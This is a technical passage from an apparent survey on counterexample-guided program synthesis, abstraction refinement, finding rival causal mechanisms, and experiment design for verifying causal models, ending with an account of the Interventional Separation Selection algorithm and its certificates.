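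Jha and colleagues' method therefore has a second oracle, the validation oracle, which checks whether a complete program is correct. This oracle might be the user or a tool that checks whether two programs are equivalent. Validation takes a lot of work, so the method uses it only once, after the solver has found that a program is unique. If the validation oracle rejects that program, no correct program can be built from the library. A correct program would fit all the examples, and the solver has already shown that every program from the library that fits them behaves like the rejected one.

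Seshia calls the assumption that the library contains the right program a "structure hypothesis". If it holds, the unique program is correct and validation is redundant.

Jha argues that validation is rarely necessary in practice. In the experiments on programs that manipulate bits, the first library was too small for 13 of the 22 problems, and the method detected this from the examples, without using the validation oracle. Jha concludes that, where no validation oracle is available, users can treat the unique program as correct "for all practical purposes".

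That goes further than the evidence. In the 13 cases, a few examples were often enough to rule out every program that an inadequate library could build. This makes sense, because each new example is another chance for a wrong program to fail. But all 13 cases came from one collection of small programs and used similar components. A library that can produce a close imitation of the right program is more dangerous than one that lacks something obvious, and the experiments did not test for such imitations.

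### Whether some counterexamples are better than others

A verifier often has many counterexamples to choose from. A programmer debugging by hand would usually prefer the simplest, and it seems plausible that a synthesizer would benefit from it too. Jha and Seshia (2014), in *Are There Good Mistakes?*, studied whether better counterexamples let CEGIS solve problems it otherwise couldn't. The question matters only for infinite classes of candidate programs, since CEGIS always finishes on a finite one.

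One of their examples is a program that accepts the grid points inside the rectangle where x and y are both between −1 and 1. The synthesizer starts by accepting every point. If the verifier always returns the wrongly accepted point nearest the centre, it may return (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which determine all four sides. An arbitrary counterexample such as (50, 70) reveals much less, because infinitely many rectangles exclude that point.

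Jha and Seshia nevertheless prove that any class CEGIS can learn with smallest counterexamples, it can also learn with arbitrary ones. The synthesizer can find the smallest counterexample by submitting the candidate's accepted points to the verifier one at a time, from smallest to largest, until the verifier rejects one. This may take many more queries, so smallest counterexamples may still save time.

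Their second result concerns a verifier that can return a counterexample only if it is smaller than some correct example already seen. The idea comes from engineers who simulate a system only for about as long as its longest known good run. Suppose the right program accepts all whole numbers below some limit, and the synthesizer has to find the limit. Every number that a candidate wrongly accepts is larger than every correct example, so this verifier never returns a counterexample. With ordinary counterexamples, the synthesizer can easily find the limit by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on until the verifier returns a counterexample, then going back one.

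An experimenter who tests only conditions milder than those already on record has the same blind spot.

Jha and Seshia also construct classes that CEGIS can learn only with this restricted verifier. In their model, the synthesizer has too little memory to store every example. The restricted verifier keeps track of the largest correct example so far, so its replies carry information about examples that the synthesizer no longer has. In their later paper, they show that this advantage disappears when the synthesizer can store every example, and the restriction then only reduces what it can learn. Someone who keeps complete records of their experiments therefore does not gain this advantage by limiting the tests.

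### Counterexamples that refine an abstraction

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) has a similar name and loop, but it deals with a system that is already fully known. The aim is to prove that the system never does something bad. Real systems have too many states to check one by one, so the tool checks a simplified model that groups many states together. The model allows everything the real system can do, and usually some things it can't.

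Suppose a counter holds a number from 0 to 7. It starts at 2 and goes up by 2 at each step, returning to 0 after 6. An engineer wants to prove that it never shows 5. The first abstract model records only whether the number is below 4. In this model the counter can go from "below 4" to "4 or more", which includes 5, so the tool reports a possible failure.

The tool then replays that path on the real counter, which goes from 2 to 4, not 5. The counterexample is therefore spurious, and it arose because the model put 4 and 5 in the same group. The tool refines the model by also recording whether the number is odd or even. In the new model the counter starts even and stays even, so it never reaches 5, which completes the proof. If the replay had ended at 5, the tool would have reported a genuine fault.

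The spurious counterexample showed a fault in the model, not the counter. It added no data, since the counter's rule was available from the start. The refinement loop for mechanisms instead keeps the same level of detail and adds a new fact about a system whose rule is unknown.

CEGAR also does not look for a unique abstraction. A model that recorded only whether the number was odd or even would have proved the same thing, and the engineer has no reason to prefer one proof to the other. According to Alur and colleagues, CEGAR resembles CEGIS because refining a model is a kind of synthesis, in which the tool has to construct an abstraction that serves its purpose.

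The table compares these procedures with the uniqueness test for mechanisms.

| Procedure | What it refines | Where answers come from | What stopping means |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEGIS | The candidate program | A verifier that has a specification | The program meets the specification on every input covered by the verifier's proof, or no program in the class does |
| Jha and colleagues' method | The set of library programs that fit the examples | An input-output oracle, then a validation oracle | One behaviour fits and the validation oracle has accepted it, or the library cannot build the right program |
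| CEGAR | The abstract model of a known system | A replay on the system's own rules | The system never does the bad thing, or the tool has found a real run in which it does |
| Uniqueness test for mechanisms | The version space | An experiment or a simulator | No permitted intervention separates the remaining candidates, or none remain; a sole survivor may still be wrong if the class lacks the true mechanism |

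## Finding rival mechanisms and choosing what separates them

The refinement loop is limited by how well it searches for rival mechanisms. The choice of experiments also matters, because a well-chosen experiment can eliminate many rivals at once.

### Listing every mechanism that fits

The most thorough search checks every member of the candidate class and keeps those that fit the evidence. In the worked example with A, B, C and D, it returns the 16 rules for D that fit the observations. It can't miss a member that fits, but with forty unseen rows it would have to list about a trillion rules.

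Some researchers list every model that predicts almost as well as the best one, a collection called a Rashomon set. *REALITrees* (2026) does this for decision trees, which classify cases through a series of simple questions. It chooses which examples a person should label next by finding those on which a committee of models disagrees. Such a committee usually consists of models trained on random resamples of the data, so it may leave out a good rival by chance. *REALITrees* instead uses all the near-optimal trees, though it can still miss a rule that no tree in its class expresses.

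Nobody can list all the neural networks that fit a dataset, so researchers look for a varied selection. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) studies networks that first detect traits in a picture and then name the animal from those traits. Its method produced five networks that recognise beavers from different mixtures of physical, behavioural and contextual traits. *DIVERSE* (2026) uses an evolutionary search to find near-optimal models that disagree. Such methods can prove that rivals exist by producing them, but failing to find any would be only weak evidence that none exist.

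### Searching with a constraint solver

A constraint solver can find a mechanism that fits the data without checking every mechanism in the class. To find another, the investigator adds a constraint that rules out the first and runs the solver again, repeating this until the solver proves that no other mechanism in the class fits.

The added constraint has to rule out a behaviour, because a solver barred only from the formula "C and B" may return "B and C" instead. The investigator should therefore require a different output in at least one row of the table. For D, the solver then finds the 16 rules one by one, and a seventeenth run proves there are no more.

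Khanzadeh and colleagues have a faster way to check only whether the surviving rules disagree. They take one intervention at a time and work out its consequences, following both possible values whenever they reach a row that the evidence leaves open. Each path ends in a predicted result. The intervention separates two surviving rules exactly when two paths with different results are both compatible with the evidence, so the solver needs to check each path only once. D has four unseen rows with two possible values each, which makes eight checks. Forty unseen rows would take 80 checks, even though a trillion rules would fit the evidence.

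The saving is smaller when an intervention passes through unseen rows of several mechanisms, because each unseen row can double the number of paths. There may also be too many interventions to try. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that deciding whether a separating intervention exists below a given cost is NP-complete, even if each variable has at most two parents and every change costs the same, so no known method is fast in every case. But if each intervention may set only a few variables, a program can try them all in a reasonable time.

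A solver can still miss rivals if the investigator's constraints leave them out. This can happen when the search keeps most of the proposed model fixed and looks for alternatives to one mechanism at a time. Suppose A copies a root variable R, and B copies A. The same observations fit a model in which B copies R and A copies B. A search that changes only A's rule can't reach that model, because A and B would then copy each other in a circle. In ReplaySCM, Batzoglou therefore also searches for coordinated changes to pairs of mechanisms, though this could still miss rivals that need three simultaneous changes.

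### The largest and smallest answers that fit

An investigator who cares about only one causal query can search for the two models that disagree about it most. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026) writes the problem as

min / max over M of the query's value in M, where M reproduces the observed probabilities and satisfies the stated assumptions.

In the drug example, the query is the recovery rate if everyone takes the drug. Each patient either takes the drug or does not (x), would or would not recover without it (a), and would or would not recover with it (b). Let q(x,ab) be the share of patients of each type, so q(0,01) is the share who don't take the drug but would recover only with it. The records then impose four constraints:

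- q(0,00) + q(0,01) = ¼ (no drug, no recovery)
- q(0,10) + q(0,11) = ¼ (no drug, recovery)
- q(1,00) + q(1,10) = ¼ (drug, no recovery)
- q(1,01) + q(1,11) = ¼ (drug, recovery)

The recovery rate under do(X=1) is q(0,01) + q(0,11) + q(1,01) + q(1,11). The last two terms always add up to ¼, and the first two can add up to anything from 0 to ½, so the rate ranges from ¼ to ¾, as before. Account B is one of the models that reach the maximum. Its most distant rival is a model at the minimum, in which the drug would help none of the patients who went without it. The intervention in the query, do(X=1), separates the two models, since the recovery rate under it would be ¾ in B and ¼ in the rival.

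The drug problem is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. Other causal diagrams lead to harder problems, in which unknown probabilities are multiplied together. Much of *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* is about when the problem stays linear.

*The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) carries out this search with neural networks. Each mechanism is a network, and the investigator supplies a causal diagram that determines which variables it may use. If two such models fit the data but disagree on the query, the algorithm returns "FAIL". In *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (2022), Xia, Pan and Bareinboim extended the method to counterfactual queries and to mixtures of observational and experimental data. They also proved that for any SCM with the given diagram, some neural model matches all the SCM's observational, interventional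 and counterfactual probabilities, so in theory the search excludes no behaviour that the diagram allows.

Training may stop before it reaches the true maximum or minimum, so if the two trained models agree, the query may be identified, or the optimiser may have failed to find the models that disagree. Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026), in *Computational Identifiability*, note that these algorithms use a statistical test to decide whether the maximum and minimum are equal, so the test could also miss a small real difference.

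The opposite error can occur if training trades a slightly worse fit for a more extreme answer. Suppose the highest recovery rate that fits is ¾, and a model that predicts a higher rate θ misfits the records by (θ − ¾)². If training maximises εθ minus the misfit, for some small weight ε, it gives θ = ¾ + ε/2, which is too high by ε/2. Because this error is proportional to ε, it can be removed by extrapolation. Training gives 0.85 with ε = 0.2 and 0.80 with ε = 0.1, and a straight line through these two results gives 0.75 at ε = 0.

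*Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026) proposes this kind of extrapolation. In its simulations, the bounds were consistently more accurate than those from the other neural methods tested. The method works only for discrete variables, and the user has to find a range of weights in which the line is nearly straight.

Bynum and colleagues' own method searches for an estimator, a function that takes the data and returns an answer to the query. They call the query computationally identifiable if some estimator in a chosen class comes within ε of the right answer with probability at least 1 − δ, averaged over models drawn from a prior distribution. The method is practical when data are scarce or no identification theorem applies, but it can miss a rival mechanism that has low prior probability. With δ = 5%, for example, an estimator could pass even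 if it were always wrong for a group of models with 1% of the prior probability. A failed search is also inconclusive, since a better estimator might exist outside the class.

### New seeds and deliberate disagreement

Retraining a model with a new random seed requires no special method and sometimes works well. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) calls ensembles of such models "a surprisingly strong baseline". It also reports that training on only the difficult examples either led to the same solutions as random ensembles or ran into misleading correlations.

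The weakness of new seeds is that every run has the same preferences. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, point out that each network in an ensemble still favours simple functions, so all of them may rely on the same easy feature. McCormick's pea networks showed a similar problem, since their shared error was much larger than their disagreement. (Asking a language model for many hypotheses carries the same risk, and *GEAR* (2025) therefore counts two hypotheses as distinct only if they give different outputs for some input.)

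Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains for disagreement directly. Suppose every cow in a set of labelled pictures stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A classifier can label all of them correctly using either the animal or the background. DivDis uses one network with several output heads, each making its own predictions. It trains every head to label these pictures correctly. It also pushes the heads towards statistically independent predictions on a second, unlabelled set of pictures from the setting where the classifier will be used.

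Independence works better here than maximum disagreement, because two heads that gave opposite answers on every new picture would still rely on the same feature.

The method then ranks the new pictures by how much the heads disagree. A person labels the top few, and the method keeps the head that gets the most right. One picture of a cow in the desert could be enough to choose between the heads. In experiments where a misleading feature matched the training labels perfectly, DivDis with 4 labels from the new setting did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128.

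*Agree to Disagree* (2022) introduced D-BAT, which tries to maximize disagreement on the unlabelled data. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) showed that the performance of both methods depends on how often the rival rules actually disagree on that data. Across six datasets, DivDis did best when the rules disagreed on half of the unlabelled examples, and D-BAT when they disagreed on all of them.

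The paper's own method, ACE, requires the user to set a minimum rate of disagreement. It trains the heads to disagree more confidently on the examples where they already disagree most. ACE beat the other methods when the minimum and the true rate were both 10%. With the minimum set to 50%, it did poorly whenever the true rate was lower, because training forced the heads to disagree on examples where the real rules agree.

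A more recent variant specifies the inputs on which the models should disagree. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains several heads to label clear satellite and aerial images correctly but encourages them to differ on artificially blurred ones. The method is meant to flag unfamiliar images, and varied guesses are enough for that, so the heads need not correspond to plausible rival rules.

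None of these methods can find rivals that agree on all the unlabelled examples, as "A and B" and "C and B" would if the examples came from passive observation. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that such methods are highly sensitive to the unlabelled data, and that adding more hypotheses does not solve the problem. The choice of learning algorithm also matters, and in the paper's standard image tests, using the second-best algorithm instead of the best reduced accuracy by up to 20 percentage points.

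### Disagreement sets

Once a search has produced rivals, the investigator can work out which evidence would eliminate them. A rival's disagreement set contains every query for which the rival and the true mechanism give different results. Here a query is one row, or cell, of D's table, written as the values of A, B and C in order, so 011 means A is 0 and B and C are 1. The true rule, "C and B", gives 1 only at 011 and 111.

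| Rival | Cells where it gives 1 | Disagreement set |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 110, 111 | 011, 110 |
| B and (A or C) | 011, 110, 111 | 110 |
| A and B and C | 111 | 011 |

A result eliminates a rival only if it comes from that rival's disagreement set, so eliminating every rival requires at least one cell from each set. In the table, only 110 can eliminate "B and (A or C)" and only 011 can eliminate "A and B and C", so the investigator needs both cells. Either cell also eliminates "A and B".

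The most demanding rivals are those that differ from the truth in the fewest places. When the class contains all 16 rules that fit the observations, each of the four unseen cells has a rival that is wrong there and nowhere else, so the investigator needs all four cells. (The two interventions in the worked example filled two cells each.)

An investigator does not know the true rule in advance, but can calculate each rival's disagreement set relative to the proposed rule. Suppose the evidence includes a cell from every such set. If the proposal fits all the results, no rival does, so it is the only rule in its class that fits. If the proposal is wrong and the true rule is in the class, the true rule is one of the rivals, so the evidence includes a cell where the result contradicts the proposal. The same short list of experiments therefore verifies or refutes the proposal, although several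 other rules may still fit after a refutation.

Disagreement sets also determine the teaching dimension of a class. To single out a rule, a teacher needs a set of examples that includes at least one from each rival's disagreement set. The teaching dimension is the smallest number of examples that is enough for the hardest rule. It is 2 for the class made up of "C and B" and the three rivals in the table, and 4 for the class of all 16 rules.

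Teaching an answer can be far easier than finding it. Angluin's learner could need 2ⁿ − 1 queries to identify a string of n binary digits, but a teacher needs only one example, the string itself with the answer "yes". Adding the possibility that no string is right removes this advantage, because a teacher can establish it only by showing "no" for all 2ⁿ strings. The teaching dimension then rises from 1 to 2ⁿ.

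### How many queries a greedy choice needs

Finding the smallest set of queries that hits every disagreement set is the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard. A simple alternative is the greedy rule, which picks the query that hits the most disagreement sets, crosses off the corresponding rivals, and repeats.

The greedy rule can't do much worse than the best possible choice. Suppose there are N rivals, at least two, and the best choice needs k queries to eliminate them all. At any stage, those k queries would together eliminate all the rivals that remain, so at least one of them would eliminate 1/k or more of them. The greedy rule picks a query at least as good. After t queries, the number of rivals left is therefore at most

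N(1 − 1/k)ᵗ ≤ N e^(−t/k).

Once t reaches k ln N, this is at most 1. The inequality is strict for t ≥ 1, so no rival can remain. The greedy rule therefore needs at most k ln N queries, rounded up.

D has 15 rivals and the best choice needs 4 cells, so the greedy rule is guaranteed to need at most 11. It also needs only 4. The first cell hits 8 of the 15 disagreement sets, and the next three hit another 4, 2 and 1.

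The greedy rule sometimes wastes a query. Suppose one query eliminates rivals 1, 2 and 3, another eliminates 4, 5 and 6, and a third eliminates 1, 2, 4 and 5. The greedy rule starts with the third query because it eliminates the most rivals, then needs the other two to eliminate 3 and 6. Those two alone would have eliminated all six.

Khanzadeh and colleagues apply a version of this bound to an investigator who must choose all the interventions in advance, without a proposal to test. Together, the interventions must separate every pair of candidates that any affordable intervention could separate. Their greedy rule picks the intervention that separates the most new pairs per unit of cost. For N candidates, the total cost is at most 1 + ln(N(N − 1)/2) times the lowest possible. This factor is about 5.8 for 16 candidates and about 28 for a million.

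An investigator who sees each result before choosing the next intervention may use fewer resources. In Khanzadeh and colleagues' experiments, every selection rule tested reached correct conclusions whenever the candidate class included the true mechanism, and the rules differed only in the resources they used.

### Telling noisy models apart

When measurements are noisy, one result rarely rules out a model, and the size of a disagreement matters as well as its existence. Statisticians developed criteria for this problem long before anyone applied counterexample-guided methods to causal models.

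George Box and William Hill proposed one in 1967. Each model i has a current probability πᵢ of being the right one. For a possible experiment, it predicts a result ŷᵢ with variance sᵢ², which includes the measurement noise. Box and Hill choose the experiment with the highest value of

½ Σ πᵢπⱼ [ (sᵢ² − sⱼ²)² / (sᵢ²sⱼ²) + (ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ)² (1/sᵢ² + 1/sⱼ²) ],

where the sum covers each pair of models once. This is an upper limit on how much the experiment can be expected to reduce uncertainty about which model is right, measured as entropy. If every prediction has the same variance s², it simplifies to Σ πᵢπⱼ(ŷᵢ − ŷⱼ)²/s². An experiment then scores well if it separates models that are both plausible and whose predictions are far apart compared with the noise.

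For example, suppose three models have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and s² is 1. An experiment for which they predict 0, 2 and 0 scores 0.96. One for which they predict 0, 0 and 3 scores only 0.81, even though the predictions are further apart, because the only prediction that differs comes from the least likely model.

Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov's criterion, published in 1975, deals with rivals that have adjustable parameters. Such a rival can often adapt to whatever data the experiment produces. Atkinson and Fedorov assume that one model is true and predicts η₁(x) at setting x, while the rival predicts η₂(x,θ) for parameters θ. They choose the share w(x) of runs at each setting so as to maximise

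min over θ of Σ w(x) [η₁(x) − η₂(x,θ)]².

The minimisation finds the best-fitting version of the rival, and the maximisation selects the experiment that this version fits worst. These operations correspond to steps 2 and 3 of the refinement loop.

Suppose the true curve is x², the rival is any straight line, and x can range from −1 to 1. Running the experiment only at the two ends can't separate them, since x² equals 1 at both and a flat line at 1 fits perfectly. The best design puts a quarter of the runs at each end and half in the middle. The best-fitting line is then flat at ½ and misses by ½ at all three settings, for an average squared error of ¼. Splitting the runs equally among the three settings gives only 2/9.

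This design depends on knowing the true curve. In practice, the experimenter fits both models to the data so far, makes the next measurement where their predictions differ most, and refits them.

Both criteria compare only the models on the experimenter's list. Box and Hill's probabilities always add up to 1, so a wrong model's probability can approach 1 if the other models on the list are worse. Khanzadeh and colleagues add that methods of this kind usually stop when the budget runs out. An expected information gain of zero would show that nothing is left to separate only if the calculation were exact and covered every surviving model.

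Sometimes the permitted experiments can't determine the effect of interest. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) considers which experiments to choose when they will still leave a range of possible answers.

### Verifying a causal graph and finding one

A causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect but omits the formulas relating them. Observations usually narrow the possibilities to a Markov equivalence class, which is a set of graphs that imply the same statistical independences. For instance, A → B → C and A ← B ← C are in the same class. Experiments have to determine the arrow directions that differ within the class.

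Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) showed in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* that N − 1 experiments, each randomising one variable, are enough to find an unknown graph of N variables when N > 2. In the worst case all N − 1 are necessary, even if the investigator chooses each experiment after seeing the earlier results.

Randomising several variables at once reduces the number of experiments to log₂N + 1, rounded down, so eight variables need four experiments instead of seven. An experiment that randomises X but not Y shows whether X directly affects Y. It cannot detect an arrow from Y to X, because randomising X cuts that arrow. To cover every pair, the investigator can give each of the eight variables a different three-digit binary label. The first experiment randomises the variables whose first digit is 1, and the next two use the second and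 third digits in the same way. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises one variable of each pair without the other.

All three experiments randomise the variable labelled 111, so none of them can reveal an arrow into it. The fourth experiment therefore randomises nothing. It shows which pairs have a direct connection, and the other three determine the directions. With seven variables, the investigator can leave out the label 111 and needs only three experiments.

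If each experiment can in practice randomise at most K variables, with K below N/2, the bound is (N/K − 1) + (N/2K) log₂K. For 16 variables, the bound is 7 experiments when K = 4, 15 when K = 1, and 5 when there is no limit.

Someone who already has a proposed graph may need far fewer experiments. *Verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (Choo, Shiragur and Bhattacharyya, 2022) assumes that observations have determined the equivalence class and that an expert has picked one graph from it, then works out how many interventions would verify that choice.

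The answer depends on "covered" edges, which are arrows whose two ends have the same parents, not counting the arrow itself. Reversing a covered edge produces a rival graph in the same equivalence class. Only an intervention that sets exactly one end of the edge can separate the two graphs. These interventions form the rival's disagreement set, so any adequate set of experiments must include one for every covered edge whose direction is still unknown. Choo and colleagues prove that meeting this condition is also enough, even though the class may contain many other rivals.

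If each intervention sets one variable, the smallest adequate set of interventions therefore targets the smallest group of variables that touches every covered edge. Finding such a group is hard for graphs in general, but a computer can do it quickly here because covered edges never form loops.

A chain of 1,000 variables, V₁ → V₂ → … → V₁₀₀₀, has only one covered edge, V₁ → V₂, so a single intervention on V₁ verifies the whole chain. Someone who knows only the equivalence class has to find the variable where the arrows start, which could be any of the 1,000. Intervening on the middle variable shows which half contains it, and repeating this on the remaining variables finds it in at most nine interventions.

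| Graph | To verify a proposed graph | To find an unknown one, in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of 1,000 variables | 1 | 9 |
| Eight variables, every pair connected | 4 | 7 |

Choo and colleagues give a search method that needs at most a constant times log n as many interventions as verification, where n is the number of variables. The chain shows that no method can guarantee a better ratio, up to the constant. This guarantee depends on choosing each intervention after seeing the last result. An investigator who had to plan them all in advance would need a number proportional to the length of the chain.

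A larger set of interventions can be easier to carry out than the smallest one. If one variable causes all the others directly, intervening on it alone verifies the graph. But if that variable is hard to change, as smoking is, and the others are easy to change, intervening on each of the others may take less effort. Investigators can also save effort by verifying only the arrows they care about, and *Subset verification and search algorithms for causal DAGs* (2023) extends the theory to this case.

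These counts assume unlimited data from every experiment. *FOCUS* (2026) notes that most graph-search methods also assume a known equivalence class. It instead seeks a stopping rule with a stated level of confidence. Choo and colleagues also exclude hidden common causes and feedback. *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph* (2025) reviews designs that allow for hidden causes. *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (2025) handles feedback by choosing the intervention expected to leave the fewest candidate graphs.

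The four-variable example violates another of these assumptions. Because C copies A exactly, C gives no further information about D once A is known, an independence that the graph doesn't imply. A method that relied on such independences could wrongly conclude that C has no direct effect on D. Even the correct graph would show only that D depends on B and C, not whether D requires both or just one.

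### Choosing what to measure

If the necessary intervention is impossible or unethical, measuring another variable can sometimes replace it. *What Should We Measure Next?* (Väänänen, Cui and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for finding which part of a causal diagram to investigate.

In the diagrams Väänänen and colleagues use, a one-way arrow stands for a direct effect and a two-way arrow for a hidden common cause. The drug example has both kinds between X and Y, so observations don't identify the drug's effect. A researcher could measure the common causes and compare patients who match on them. Or the researcher could measure the steps through which the drug acts, estimate the drug's effect on those steps and their effect on recovery, and combine the two estimates. Väänänen and colleagues call adding either set of variables to the diagram "expanding" an arrow.

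In a larger diagram, most expansions may be useless. Hedges are the structures that prevent identification, and expanding an arrow makes the effect identifiable exactly when the arrow belongs to every hedge. Finding such an arrow resembles finding a query that hits every disagreement set, except that a single arrow must hit every hedge.

The standard identification algorithm stops at the first obstruction, but Väänänen and colleagues' version continues and collects others. For each obstruction, it lists the arrows whose expansion might remove that obstruction. It then keeps only the arrows that appear on every list and tests whether expanding each one identifies the effect. In a diagram with n variables, at most 2n − 2 arrows need this final test.

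One of their examples has five variables, Z, X, A, B and Y. The algorithm finds three obstructions, each with a list of arrows. Two of the lists contain the one-way arrow Z → X and the two-way arrow between Z and X. The third contains Z → X, A → Y, B → Y and the two-way arrows between Z and A and between Z and B. Only Z → X is on all three lists, and the final test confirms that it works. The researcher should therefore measure the steps by which Z affects X, even though the question is about the effect of X on Y.

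The paper's checks covered more than 469 million unidentified cases with up to six variables. Expanding a single arrow was enough in 92.3% of cases with three variables but only 55.2% of those with six. On diagrams with 160 variables, the algorithm was typically about 1,900 times faster than testing every arrow when the diagrams were dense, but only about six times faster when they were sparse.

The method assumes that every combination of values can occur, including those of the newly measured variable. Account B of the drug example violates this because the patients whom the drug would cure never take it, so even complete records of both coins would not reveal the drug's effect. The method also requires the new measurements to account for the whole arrow from X to Y. If the drug worked in ten ways and the researcher measured nine of them, a direct arrow would remain, and the effect would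 still be unidentified.

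## Certifying that all surviving models agree

An investigator often doesn't need to reduce the version space to a single mechanism. Someone who plans only modest interventions can work with several surviving mechanisms if they all predict the same results for those interventions. Khanzadeh and colleagues designed Interventional Separation Selection (ISS), published in September 2026, around this weaker goal. The investigator picks a maximum cost R, and ISS runs experiments until the survivors agree on every permitted intervention that costs R or less. ISS takes the arrows of the causal graph as given and tests the rules that go with them, whereas Choo and colleagues verify the arrows.

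### Separation cost

ISS starts from one observed case, such as a single patient or image, and keeps its background conditions fixed. It penalizes an intervention more the further the intervention moves the system from that case. Each on/off variable has a weight, and the penalty for changing such variables is their total weight. Holding a variable at its present value adds no penalty.

The separation cost of two mechanisms is the lowest cost of any permitted intervention for which they predict different results. If no such intervention exists, the separation cost is infinite.

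In the system with A, B, C and D, suppose the observed case has all four variables at 1 and every change has weight 1. Passive observation leaves four rows of D's table undetermined.

| Row (A, B, C) | Cheapest intervention that reveals it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | set C to 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | set A to 0 and hold C at 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | set B and C to 0 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | set A and B to 0 and hold C at 1 | 2 |

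"C and B" differs from "A and B" in the top two rows, so the separation cost of that pair is 1. It differs from "C and (B or not A)" only in the bottom row, so the separation cost of that pair is 2.

With R = 1, ISS fills the top two rows and stops. Four of the 16 rules are left, and they disagree only about interventions that cost 2. With R = 2, ISS fills the other two rows as well, and only "C and B" remains.

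The guarantee applies only to the observed case. If all four variables had started at 0, interventions of cost 1 would have revealed the bottom two rows of the table instead of the top two.

### The limit on learning from observation

An investigator who runs no experiments can still pick one of the mechanisms that fit and hope that it is right. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove a limit on how well any such method can do. Let d(P, P′) be the share of interventions, among those that cost at most r, for which mechanisms P and P′ predict different results. For any method that learns from observations alone, some mechanism in the version space would give it an expected error of at least

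½ max d(P, P′),

where the maximum covers all pairs in the version space.

The proof extends the earlier argument about the lamp, whose records were the same whichever rule was true. Suppose P and P′ disagree on 40% of the interventions. Wherever they disagree, the method's answer is wrong for at least one of them. Its error rates under P and P′ therefore add up to at least 40%, so the larger is at least 20%.

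The records affect this floor only through which table rows they fill, so a larger sample lowers it only by filling rare rows that were still empty. The theorem is about the worst case, so a method with a well-chosen preference among mechanisms may do much better on the actual system, but the records aren't enough to confirm that it has.

### The algorithm and its certificate

ISS runs as follows:

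1. Collect every mechanism in the class that fits the records and the observed case.
2. Find the cheapest permitted intervention for which any two of these mechanisms predict different results. If it costs more than R, or if there is none, stop and issue the certificate.
3. Run the intervention on the real system.
4. Discard every mechanism that predicted a different result and return to step 2. If none remain, report that the true mechanism was not in the class.

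If the class contains the true mechanism and the results are exact, the certificate guarantees that every survivor agrees with the real system on every permitted intervention that costs at most R, including those nobody ran. Step 4 never discards the true mechanism under these conditions, so it is one of the survivors when ISS stops. At that point no two survivors disagree on any intervention within R, so none disagrees with the true mechanism.

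This argument does not rely on probability. An investigator can also check the stopping condition without knowing the true mechanism, because the condition depends only on the surviving models' predictions.

The choice of interventions in step 2 affects how much work a certificate takes, but not its soundness. Leaving mechanisms out of step 1 can affect soundness, because a certificate computed from a sample of the version space covers only that sample.

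Some explanations differ in their background conditions rather than their rules, and for these an inspection may take far less effort than an experiment. Suppose an alarm rings if any of ten sensors is on or if a hidden fault is present, and all ten sensors are currently on. To find out by intervention whether the fault is present, the investigator has to switch off all ten. Opening the case and looking at the wiring also gives the answer, without changing anything. ISS can use such verified facts to eliminate candidates before the first experiment.

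### How many interventions a certificate needs

Any method that always issues correct certificates has a minimum cost. Suppose P is true and P′ is a rival whose separation cost from P is at most R. If the method never runs an intervention that separates them, it gets the same results whichever is true and issues the same certificate, which is wrong in one of the two cases. The method must therefore separate P from every such rival, so its total cost is at least the largest of their separation costs.

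A similar argument gives a minimum number of interventions when each result is a yes or a no. The mechanisms fall into C groups, where members of a group agree on everything within R. Two mechanisms from different groups must produce different sequences of results, and neither sequence may be the beginning of the other. Otherwise the method would stop at the same point and issue the same certificate for both. Since t yes-or-no results allow at most 2ᵗ such sequences, some mechanism in the class requires at least log₂C interventions. The rules for D form 4 groups when R is 1 and 16 when R is 2, so the minimum is two interventions in the first case and four in the second. ISS uses the minimum in both cases.

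Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that finding a low-cost separating intervention is NP-complete by turning a logic puzzle into a causal model. The model's root variables are the puzzle's unknowns. In the observed case they are all 0, which does not solve the puzzle. A network of "and", "or" and "not" rules computes whether a setting of the roots is a solution. The rival model is identical except that its final output is always 0. If the investigator may set only the roots, an intervention separates the two models exactly when it solves the puzzle. A fast way to find separating interventions would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly too.

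If the investigator can set every variable, a program can easily decide whether any intervention separates two models. It compares their rules one by one and, where two rules differ, sets their inputs directly. Finding the separating intervention that sets the fewest variables can still be hard, because one change upstream may change several of those inputs at once.

### Noisy records and continuous variables

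If some recorded outputs are wrong, the true mechanism may not fit the records perfectly, and ISS would then exclude it in step 1. Khanzadeh and colleagues therefore also keep mechanisms that almost fit.

Suppose a system has one variable with a rule to learn, and the data contain only one row of its table, recorded three times. Each recorded output is wrong with probability 10%. The majority of the three outputs is then wrong 2.8% of the time, but all three are wrong only 0.1% of the time. If the investigator accepts a 1% risk of discarding the true rule, ISS keeps both possible values for the row after a 2–1 split and only the recorded value when all three outputs agree. The certificate is then correct with probability at least 99%, but eliminating the extra candidates takes more interventions. This version requires a known noise rate and still treats the results of interventions as exact.

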